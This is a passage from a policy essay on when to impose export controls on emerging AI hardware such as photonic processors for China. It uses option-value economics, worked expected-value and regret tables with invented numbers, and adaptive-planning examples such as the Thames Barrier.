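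Affected companies' imports of the restricted products from all countries combined fell by 55 per cent. Their research spending rose by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent, relative to the other group. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products more than quadrupled their related patent applications, but the increase was only 0.07 applications per company a year. The affected companies' sales fell by about 3 per cent, so the extra research did not fully make up for the lost imports in the period studied.

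The results depend partly on the method. When Liu and colleagues matched companies more closely, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. A third method gave similar estimates with much more uncertainty. Patent applications are an imperfect measure of innovation, though the number of patents later granted also rose.

The study supports the claim that export controls can stimulate research in the target country, but it does not test whether companies turn to a different kind of technology. Patents unrelated to the restricted products also rose by about 42 per cent, but they could cover almost anything. A direct test would compare Chinese research on photonic and analogue computing, before and after each control, with Chinese research on ordinary chips and with research in the same fields in countries that faced no controls. Until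 someone does this, it is reasonable to think that controls strengthen China's interest in alternatives, but not that they created it, since Beijing was already funding alternative chip materials and designs in the late 2010s.

### The cost of each mistake

The satellite rules are the best guide to the cost of controlling too much. American space companies estimated that they lost $588 million a year in sales in 2003–06 and roughly $250 million to $500 million a year in 2009–12. At those rates, losses over the 15 years of the rules would total about $4 billion to $9 billion. A control on photonic processors would cost far less today because the industry is so small.

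The harm from acting late is much harder to express in money. Nobody knows how much military or economic advantage China gained from the DUV machines and memory it bought before the deadlines. Companies can list the sales they lost to a control, but the harm from a missing control may stay secret or never become clear. Officials who compare only the available figures will therefore tend to underestimate the harm from delay.

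A control imposed too early is also easier to correct than one imposed too late. BIS can withdraw an unnecessary rule within months if Congress has not written it into law, although lost customers may not return. When a control comes too late, governments cannot recall the machines already in Chinese factories. This difference favours early action when the control is narrow, the supplier has no close substitute and officials can easily lift the restriction, as with EUV. It does not favour early action on goods that other countries also sell, because their companies would supply the buyer anyway.

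These cases don't show how often governments act too early or too late. They are well known because they clearly failed or succeeded, and researchers rarely study the many listings that caused little trouble. There is also no list of the technologies that officials considered controlling, left alone and never had reason to worry about. The EUV, DUV and memory controls are not independent tests, because they involve the same rival, some of the same companies and a single decade. It is also debatable which controls came too early and which came too late, since the supercomputer limits were too strict for desktop computers and too weak for clusters.

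Four cases would be too few to estimate how often controls come too late, even if they had been chosen at random. If two of four independent controls had come too late, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7 to 93 per cent.

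## Calculating when to act: the value of waiting

Past cases are too few to show how often late controls fail, but a government can still compare acting now with waiting by estimating what each would cost and how much harm it would prevent. Economists first developed a theory of such decisions for forests, roads and factories. It centres on option value, the gain from delaying a costly, hard-to-reverse decision until more information is available.

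AI policy in general has the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, calls it the "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Where the idea comes from

Two papers introduced option value in 1974. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher considered whether to preserve natural land or develop it. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't dislike risk.

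A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a road through a forest would be worth 3 to its users over the next ten years and 12 after that. Nobody values the forest today, but in ten years it will turn out to be worth either 0 or 20, with equal chances. A planner who compares the road with the forest's average value, 10, builds at once and expects to gain 15. A planner who waits ten years gives up the road's first 3 but can then choose the road (12) if the forest is worthless or the forest (20) if it is not. These average 16, so waiting is better.

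Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula, in which E means the average over all possible outcomes:

option value = E[value of the best choice] − value of the choice that is best on average

Here that is 16 − 12, or 4. Waiting costs only 3, so the planner should wait. If the road were worth 5 in its first ten years, waiting would cost 5, and the planner should build it now.

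Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that can build a factory now or later holds something like a call option, which is the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option, so it is worthwhile only if the expected profit exceeds the value of keeping the choice open. Fisher showed that this version and the environmental one are mathematically equivalent.

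Both versions require that the decision maker learn something by waiting and still be able to act on it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, likewise warns that a delay counts as an option only if it leads to a meaningful later decision. The second condition is more doubtful for controls on new hardware, because the machines may already be in Chinese factories by the time officials are sure they matter.

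### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

The road example has only one irreversible choice, but a government deciding on a policy usually faces two. In *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2006) points out that the sunk costs of a policy, such as equipment that power stations must buy to clean their smoke, favour waiting. Environmental damage can also be permanent, which favours acting early. Ignoring the sunk costs biases a cost-benefit analysis towards adopting the policy, and ignoring the permanent damage biases it against adopting it.

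Chip controls involve both kinds of irreversibility. If officials act early and displacement never comes, toolmakers will have lost customers who are hard to win back, and if officials wait and displacement does come, Chinese factories will already have machines that are hard to recover. Neither irreversibility would matter if everyone knew the outcome in advance, because nobody would later want to change the decision.

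Uncertainty can raise the standard for acting considerably. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) models a government choosing when to pay a sunk cost to end emissions of a pollutant whose harm changes unpredictably. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should act once the harm it would avoid equals the cost. In Pindyck's basic model, that harm must reach γ/(γ − 1) times the cost, where γ is above 1 and falls as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4 per cent and no expected trend in the harm, this multiple is about 1.4 when yearly volatility is 10 per cent and 2 when it is 20 per cent.

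This result doesn't apply well to chip equipment. Pindyck explains that adopting the climate policy commits society to its whole cost, while a short delay adds only a short period of emissions. A short delay in controlling machines can do much more damage, because buyers who expect a control may rush to stock up, as some Chinese chipmakers probably did with DUV machines in 2023.

A possible catastrophe justifies early action only if acting would make the catastrophe less likely or less severe. Pindyck describes a model by Clarke and Reed in which pollution may trigger a permanent disaster. If the risk rises steeply with pollution, people should pollute less, but if the risk is the same whatever they do, they should pollute more and enjoy the benefits while they can. Similarly, displacement could do great harm, but an early ban on exporting American photonic processors would do little about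 a Chinese design made on Chinese machines.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Real ones would have to come from evidence such as toolmakers' lost sales and the record of past controls. Suppose displacement has a 5 per cent chance of happening and would cost 100. The government can do one of three things:

- Act now, with a control that costs 4 and would prevent 60 of the 100.
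- Watch for signs, which costs 0.2, and impose a control if they appear. The watchers catch 80 per cent of real cases and raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others. The late control also costs 4 but prevents only 40.
- Do nothing.

Doing nothing has a value of 0, and the values of the other two options are gains or losses relative to it. Acting now yields 0.05 × 60 − 4 = −1, so at this probability it is worse than doing nothing.

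Watching can turn out in four ways:

| Outcome | Chance | Gain or loss, before the cost of watching |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement comes and the watchers see it | 4% | +36 |
| Displacement comes and they miss it | 1% | 0 |
| Displacement does not come, but they raise a false alarm | 9.5% | −4 |
| Displacement does not come and there is no alarm | 85.5% | 0 |

The first outcome contributes 1.44 on average, and false alarms subtract 0.38. Subtracting the 0.2 spent on watching leaves +0.86, the best result of the three choices. False alarms reduce the total more than the spending on watching does, so better tests of the hardware could be worth more than cheaper ones.

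The best choice depends on the probability of displacement, p. Acting now yields 60p − 4, and watching yields 29.2p − 0.6. Watching is better than doing nothing once p exceeds about 2 per cent, and acting now is better than watching once p exceeds about 11 per cent. The last column of the table below shows the results if the late control prevents only 10.

| Chance of displacement | Act now | Watch, late control prevents 40 | Watch, late control prevents 10 |
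|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −3.40 | −0.31 | −0.55 |
| 5% | −1.00 | +0.86 | −0.34 |
| 8% | +0.80 | +1.74 | −0.18 |
| 11% | +2.60 | +2.61 | −0.03 |
| 15% | +5.00 | +3.78 | +0.18 |

The advantage of watching also depends on how much of the control's cost is sunk. Suppose the government could recover half the cost by lifting the control once displacement had clearly not happened. At 5 per cent, acting now would then yield +0.90 and watching +1.05, so the choice would be close.

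A cheaper control also narrows the gap. If acting now cost less than about 2.1 and still prevented 60, it would be better than watching even at 5 per cent. A performance threshold that no current photonic processor reaches might cost that little, but it would probably prevent much less than 60, since China can design its own processors.

### If the late control comes too late

When the late control prevents only 10, watching is not the best choice at any probability, even though the watchers are just as good at spotting displacement as before. At 5 per cent, watching yields −0.34, so doing nothing is best. Above about 6.7 per cent, acting now is best.

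An alarm raises the probability of displacement from 5 to about 30 per cent, because displacement is really coming in 4 of every 13.5 alarms. That is high enough to justify a control that costs 4 and prevents a loss of 40, which is worth imposing at any probability above 10 per cent. If the control prevents a loss of only 10, it is worth imposing only above 40 per cent, so officials should ignore the alarm. They would lose only the 0.2 they spent on watching, but they would gain nothing from it.

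Waiting therefore makes sense only if late controls still work. At a 5 per cent chance of displacement, the late control has to prevent at least 18.5 for watching to be worthwhile. The DUV controls of 2023 suggest that it may not. A late control would work better if it also covered spare parts and repairs, or if the new hardware still needed high-bandwidth memory from a few foreign suppliers.

Preparation can make a late control more effective. If drafting definitions and reaching agreements with allies in advance let a late control prevent harm of 40 instead of 10, the value of watching would rise from −0.34 to +0.86. The preparation would be worth doing if it cost less than 0.86. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* makes a similar distinction for companies. A company that only waits keeps its choice open but learns nothing about using AI in its own work, while one that runs a small pilot can make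 better use of the choice later.

Officials could also limit how fast irreversible changes happen while they are still learning. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who learns about a risky technology by letting companies use more of it and by letting time pass. The companies may care too little about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how much companies can scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. A company that goes slower than the cap doesn't weaken that guarantee, because going slower keeps open the option of stopping if bad news comes.

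The model assumes the regulator has authority over the company, so it does not apply to factories in China. But a government could place a similar cap on exports of specialised machines. If the Dutch government had capped ASML's machine sales to China in the second half of 2023 at their first-half level, it would have temporarily kept about €2.9 billion of machines out of China. Many of those were ordinary machines for mature-node factories, so a cap on only the restricted machine models would have stopped fewer sales and done less commercial harm.

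### How large the likelier failures are

In the example, the government has only one problem, but the present controls already leak. Critics can reasonably object that officials should deal with the leaks they can see before preparing for a hardware change that will probably never happen.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, gives an idea of the sizes involved. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. In one scenario, the US government takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent computing power through American hyperscalers. In the other, it enforces limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales to China. Each scenario has two versions, depending on how well China expands its production of conventional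 chips:

| US lead in 2030 | Weak growth in Chinese chip output | Strong growth |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would double the American lead in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030, growth in Chinese chip output would matter just as much as enforcement, with each changing China's installed computing power by about 13 or 14 on a scale where the US has 100 in every case. China would have about 6 with strict enforcement and weak growth, 20 with either strict enforcement and strong growth or a transactional approach and weak growth, and 33 with a transactional approach and strong growth.

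To matter as much by 2030, photonic or analogue hardware would have to supply the same amount, about 14 per cent of installed US computing power. Nothing on sale comes close. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. At 1.25 kilowatts per H100, that would be about 1.2 million chips. The Shanghai Jiao Tong photonics line would need at least 60 years to match them at today's performance per core, even if every core it made worked.

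Licensing decisions also have a large effect in other estimates, though these measure different things. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if no American AI chips reached China, legally or otherwise. If the US government approved exports of Nvidia's B30A, a chip designed for the Chinese market, the ratio would fall below 4.

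CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* suggests that China's own output will grow slowly. CFR estimates that even if Huawei made 4 million AI chips in 2027, they would provide only about 2 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's production that year. If CFR is right, a new kind of hardware would make the most difference under strict enforcement, because China would then be furthest behind. Adding 14 to China's total would cut the American lead from 17 times to 5 in that case, but only from 3 times to about 2 if the United States took the transactional approach and Chinese output grew strongly. Preparing for displacement is therefore worth more to a government that enforces its present controls.

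Priorities also depend on how quickly AI advances. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI models. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think the United States has only a short time to use its lead. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others see this as a normal step in AI development and argue that tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips. If the next few years are decisive, smuggling and remote access deserve most of the effort, because photonic processors are unlikely to be ready in time. If progress is more gradual, changes in computing hardware in the 2030s matter more.

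### Competition for regulators' attention

An extra hour of an official's time may do more good when spent on a smaller or less likely problem. Suppose weak enforcement has a 90 per cent chance of causing a harm of 30. The expected loss is 27, more than five times the expected loss from displacement in the example. Watching for displacement costs 0.2 and brings a benefit of 1.06 before subtracting that cost. Spending the same 0.2 on enforcement would do more good only if it prevented more than about 4 per cent of the loss of 27. A few extra inspectors might easily achieve that in an understaffed office, but perhaps not in one that already had hundreds.

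BIS looks more like an understaffed office. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reported in November that former officials described "chaos" and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reported objections from both parties to proposed cuts to the bureau's budget. Some of the failures may have had little to do with staff numbers, though, since more inspectors would not have helped if senior officials had decided not to use their findings. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November, after the reports came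 out.

According to Powers, the department is now emphasising enforcement. Watching for new hardware need not take many people away from that work, because it requires engineers who can test a photonic card, perhaps at a national laboratory, whereas smuggling cases require investigators. Drafting definitions and negotiating with allies would compete more directly with enforcement, since both take up the time of the lawyers and senior officials who handle present controls. A broad ban on older chipmaking equipment would compete most, so the objection is strongest there.

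According to Rhodium Group, any coherent policy, whether strict or transactional, first requires closing the routes for smuggling and unregulated remote access. It expects the government to follow neither approach fully, partly for fear of Chinese retaliation. Preparations for displacement may therefore have to survive several changes of policy before anyone needs them, which makes it more important to keep them cheap.

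### Where the calculation can mislead

The example measures lost sales and the harm from displacement in the same unit, and the result is sensitive to the figure for the harm. If both the harm and the amount of harm the controls prevented were doubled, watching would still be the best choice at 5 per cent. If both were more than about 2.3 times the original figures, acting now would be better. Nobody can estimate the military and political harm from losing control over AI hardware to within a factor of 2.3.

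Controls may also only postpone the harm. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment at home. If an early control postponed a single loss of 100 by five years, it would be worth about 18 at a discount rate of 4 per cent, far less than the 60 in the example. The delay could be worth much more if it covered a decisive period in AI development, or if the United States used the time to develop better hardware.

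Unlike a forest affected by a road planner's decision, China would react to what the United States did. Suppose an early control led China to invest more in other hardware and raised the chance of displacement from 5 to 7 per cent. Acting now would then yield −1.8 instead of −1, even though the control still prevented 60 of the harm. China could also hide its progress. If watching caught only half of real cases, it would yield +0.32 instead of +0.86, and if it caught fewer than about a third, it would no longer be worthwhile. Announcing in advance which signs would lead to a control could give China more reason to hide them or to stock up beforehand.

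The probability of displacement is the hardest number to estimate. In the main example, two experts who put it at 3 and 8 per cent should both choose to watch, even though their estimates differ widely. If they put it at 1 and 15 per cent, one should do nothing and the other should act now, and there is no record of similar events to settle the disagreement. Governments can also compare plans using methods that don't require an agreed probability.

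## Planning when the odds are disputed

Experts may disagree so much about the probability of displacement that no calculation can settle whether to act now or wait. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) call this deep uncertainty, which arises when analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how good or bad each would be. All three conditions apply to new AI hardware. Engineers have not settled how large optical cores can grow, no record of similar events gives a probability, and the American and Dutch governments value ASML's sales differently.

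Robust decision making is a method for choosing a policy that does reasonably well in a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

### How robust decision making works

The method has five main steps:

1. List the possible policies, the uncertainties outside the government's control, the measures of success, and the ways in which these might affect one another.
2. Use a computer model to run each policy in hundreds to millions of futures. Each future is one guess about how the world works.
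3. Choose a policy that looks promising and search for the futures in which it fails.
4. Revise the policy to do better in those futures, then test it again.
5. When revisions no longer help much, describe the futures in which the policy still fails, so that decision makers know what they are betting on.

Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. Every fixed policy they tested, from staying the course to a crash effort, did badly in some plausible futures. They then tried ten-year environmental targets, with yearly adjustments to meet them, and added a "safety valve" that relaxed the effort if it became too expensive. This last version did well compared with the alternatives on four measures of success. They also asked colleagues to invent surprises and tested the policy against those. They did not recommend the policy to governments,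 because the model lacked the necessary detail.

An export control could have a safety valve too. For example, BIS could suspend a control on photonic equipment if toolmakers' lost sales passed a set amount.

### A regret table

Lempert and colleagues compare policies by their regret, an idea they take from the statistician L. J. Savage. Regret is the gap between a policy's result and the best result that any listed policy achieves in the same future. When the results are losses, the formula is:

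regret = loss under this policy − smallest loss under any listed policy in that future

A policy can therefore end in a large loss and still have no regret, if every alternative would have done at least as badly.

The table below applies this to four policies, using invented numbers. "Watch and prepare" means tracking the signposts, drafting rules in advance and imposing a control if strong signs appear. The narrow control covers powerful photonic and analogue processors and the know-how behind them. The broad control covers the machines that make these processors. Each cell gives the total loss, including the cost of the policy, with the regret in brackets.

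| Policy | CMOS holds | Optical links spread | Partial displacement | Fast displacement | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 40 (22) | 100 (45) | 45 |
| Watch and prepare | 1 (1) | 2 (2) | 20 (2) | 70 (15) | 15 |
| Narrow control now | 3 (3) | 6 (6) | 18 (0) | 75 (20) | 20 |
| Broad control now | 20 (20) | 30 (30) | 30 (12) | 55 (0) | 30 |

The broad control does the most harm if optical links spread, because makers of those links need much of the same equipment. The "watch and prepare" policy has the smallest worst-case regret, although it is not the best policy in any of the four futures.

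This result depends heavily on how well a late control works. If watch and prepare led to a loss of 80 in fast displacement instead of 70, its worst regret would be 25, and the narrow control would be the better choice, with a worst regret of 20. The two policies would tie if that loss were 75.

Fast displacement is also the future for which the watch-and-prepare strategy most needs revision. Suppose officials agreed with allies on a cap on machine sales that they could impose within weeks. If this agreement added 1 to the loss in each of the other three futures but cut the loss in fast displacement from 70 to 62, the strategy's worst regret would fall from 15 to 7.

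Planners can introduce probabilities at the end, to show which disagreements affect the choice. With the original numbers, the broad control beats watch and prepare on average only if the chance of fast displacement is above 40 per cent, whatever the odds of the other futures. Two experts who put that chance at 2 and 30 per cent can therefore both reject the broad control. The choice between watch and prepare and doing nothing is closer. Doing nothing is better on average if the combined chance of partial and fast displacement is below about 3 per cent, and watch and prepare is better if it is above about 9 per cent. Between those figures, the better option depends on how the experts divide the odds among the four futures.

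### The choice of futures can decide the result

Critics can object that the choice of futures determines which policy ranks best. If officials left out both kinds of displacement, the no-change policy would have zero regret. If they added an even worse kind, with a loss of 120 under the broad control and at least 180 under the other policies, the broad control would have the smallest worst regret. This would be true even if the added future had a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

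Removing a policy that nobody was going to choose can also change which policy wins. Suppose again that watch and prepare leads to a loss of 80 in fast displacement, so that the narrow control wins. If officials then remove the broad control from the list, the smallest loss in that future becomes 75. The worst regret falls to 5 for watch and prepare and 6 for the narrow control, so watch and prepare wins again.

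Lempert and colleagues acknowledge several flaws in choosing a policy only by its worst regret. The rule can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters, it gives no weight to how many people hold a view, and participants can manipulate the result by misstating their beliefs. They therefore look for small regret across many futures and several measures of success, and tell decision makers where the chosen policy still fails. They also think leaving out an important future is worse than including an impossible one, which analysts can remove later.

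This reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because people still build the model that generates the futures. A government could let toolmakers, allied governments and enforcement officials add their own futures and policies, then publish the additions that change the result. A recommendation that still held after all these additions would be much more convincing than one based on four columns.

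### Adaptive pathways

Watching for signs helps only if officials have worked out what to do when one appears. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to plan this. The planner sets a long-term goal, commits to a few actions now, and prepares a framework for choosing later ones.

Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, explain that every action may eventually reach a tipping point, where conditions have changed so much that it no longer achieves the goal. Planners often draw the possible sequences of actions like a metro map, with time or changing conditions along one side. They also choose signals that show when to switch. A signal has to come early enough to leave time for the switch:

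latest date for the decision = date of the tipping point − time needed to put the next action in place

Fab-centred controls would reach their tipping point when a country without access to advanced chips could get competitive computing power from mature-node factories. The signposts described earlier could serve as the signals, and a trigger would set the level at which each one leads to action.

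### The Thames Estuary plan

London's flood defences are an example of this kind of planning. They include the Thames Barrier, whose steel gates close against high tides, and many kilometres of river walls. In 2012 the Environment Agency, England's flood authority, published a plan for protecting the estuary until 2100. According to its *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency reviews the estuary every five years and updates the plan every ten. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) describes ten indicators, including sea level, river flows and the number of people at risk.

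Monitoring showed that sea level was rising faster than before, so in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* the Environment Agency moved the deadline for improving defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also moved the deadline for deciding the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. Waiting had already been useful, because the agency learned that the options were much closer in costs and benefits than it had thought in 2012. It favoured two options then, but is now keeping all of them open.

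The warning may still have come too late for an orderly decision. Greenwich Wire (2026), a London news site, relayed an August Financial Times report that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates were closing more often than expected. The present plan is to decide in 2040 and have a working defence in 2070. If the work takes those 30 years, a replacement for 2060 needs a decision by 2030, and one for 2050 needed a decision in 2020. The government could perhaps build faster, but the example shows how quickly new information can shorten the time a plan allows.

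The barrier also shows why a trigger needs a precise definition. The agency wants to close it no more than 50 times a year, to leave enough time for maintenance. It closed 50 times in the stormy winter of 2013–14, but the agency told Carbon Brief, a climate news site, that its figures were averages over time. One bad winter therefore did not mean London needed a new barrier. Similarly, one excellent result from a photonic chip should not by itself trigger an export control.

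Setting a trigger for an action does not secure the money for it either. The IET, a British engineering institution, expected the flood plan to cost £16 billion and reported a funding gap. According to the IET, the August report estimated that replacing the barrier alone would cost £20 billion or more.

Planning for the Thames is easier than planning for AI hardware in one respect, because the sea does not react to the plan. Chinese companies could respond to planned controls by hiding their progress or buying machines before a deadline.

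### Uses in AI and export policy

Nobody appears to have published an analysis that tests an export control with robust decision making. Several recent works on AI recommend a similar approach without doing the calculations. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) calls for rules that would work in several plausible futures, because experts disagree about how AI will develop by 2030. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible.

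IFP applies the idea to AI development. It recommends some preparation now so that the government has the option to slow AI progress, but says that using this option is not a decision to take lightly. "Watch and prepare" makes the same distinction between building an option and using it.

AI companies already use triggers in their safety policies. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit to stronger safeguards when a model reaches a set level of capability. These triggers mainly govern what each company does with its own models. They do little to coordinate the response of governments, cloud providers and other companies if prevention fails.

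Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios. Companies and government agencies would state in advance what would make them act, what they would do and which resources they would use. The registry's staff would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A registry for computing hardware could show, for example, that the United States expected to restrict a machine within months while the Netherlands expected to need two years.

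### An illustration of a staged plan

The following plan illustrates how signposts, triggers and controls could fit together. It is not a recommendation, and its numbers are invented.

| Stage | Trigger | Expires after | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft control text, consult allies, and require companies to report large sales of photonic and analogue processors | Such processors are on commercial sale (already met) | 3 years | End the reporting duty and keep the drafts |
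| 2. Control inputs and know-how that only these processors need, and cap sales of specialised machines at the previous year's level | Two independent tests, at least six months apart, show half the speed per watt of the best digital chip on a full AI workload | 2 years | Lift the controls if the figure falls below a quarter, or if countries outside the agreement sell equivalent inputs |
| 3. Control the specialised machines, spare parts and servicing | A hyperscaler places a large repeat order, or the new hardware supplies 5 per cent of new AI computing power in any major country | 2 years | Return to the cap if the share stays below 2 per cent for a year, or if toolmakers' losses pass an agreed limit |

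The stage 2 trigger compares new hardware with the best digital chip on sale, so the standard rises as digital chips improve. The levels for lifting a control are lower than those for imposing it, to keep small changes in test results from repeatedly switching the control on and off.

Equipment controls come last because they cost the most and affect the most unrelated products. The serious drawback of this order is that delay does more lasting harm with machines than with the other goods. The stage 2 cap is meant to limit purchases while officials decide whether they need the full control. If China could make the machines itself, the cap would do little, and officials should skip the equipment controls altogether.

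The Stage 1 work of studying the technology and drafting a definition in advance could also cut the time for a new listing from about 20 months to about 8, if allies had already agreed to the text.

If a control has an expiry date, officials must justify it again to keep it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends building revision and rollback into AI policies from the start, and warns that early measures can push a system onto a path that is hard to correct with later rules. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that controls can also lose their effect when nobody changes them. But buyers may wait for a control with an expiry date to lapse, and companies can lobby against it at each renewal.

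### Published or secret triggers

Publishing a trigger lets companies plan their investments and allies prepare matching rules. It may also make allies more willing to cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a climate disaster. When they did not know where the dangerous threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. Allied governments asked to give up sales of chipmaking machines face a similar problem, but they may also disagree about whether there is a danger.

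The main objection is that publishing a trigger encourages stockpiling. Suppose a Chinese factory normally buys one specialised machine a month, and a control takes effect eight months after its trigger. If the factory tripled its orders during those eight months, it would get 24 machines instead of 8. Companies could also design chips to stay just below a published level, as Nvidia did with an earlier US limit, or avoid the independent tests that would trigger a control.

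Keeping a trigger secret does less to prevent stockpiling than it seems, because buyers can guess that controls are coming. BIS had announced no trigger for its controls on high-bandwidth memory, yet Chinese companies stocked up months before the rule. A trigger that several allied governments had negotiated would be even harder to keep secret.

As a compromise, Mengesha suggests that the registry could make its scenarios public but show the detailed response plans only to the relevant organisations. For chip controls, governments could publish the signposts and the triggers for the first two stages, but share the exact trigger for equipment controls only with allies. The cap could then take effect on the day officials announced it. In the example, the factory would get 8 machines during the eight months, however many it ordered. It could still stock up before the announcement, so officials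 would need to watch for unusual orders before stage 2.

### When governments ignore their own triggers

A government may also fail to act when a trigger is met. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision makers can pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices, hoping the problem will go away or become somebody else's responsibility. Mengesha adds that organisations resist fixed triggers because these limit their freedom, and that false alarms create pressure to relax the standards. Without steady funding, monitoring turns into occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

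The American record gives some support to this objection, since officials took more than five years to replace a measure of supercomputer performance they knew was outdated. The Thames plan is more encouraging, at least for monitoring. The Environment Agency carried out reviews after 5 and 10 years, and in August 2026 it added a summary of the 15-year review to its web page *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). Paying for a new barrier on time will be a harder test for the government.

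An independent panel could decide whether a trigger has been met, so officials could not quietly redefine it. BIS could also write some measures to take effect automatically unless the Commerce Secretary published reasons for stopping them. Mengesha suggests that companies could put up money they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers, but such a penalty would mean little to a government.

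Automatic action is risky when false alarms are common. In the earlier example of watching for displacement, about 70 per cent of alarms were false. Automatic triggers therefore suit measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as reporting duties or a temporary cap on machine sales. For equipment controls, a trigger should require officials to decide publicly by a fixed date whether to impose the control, and to explain why if they decide against it.
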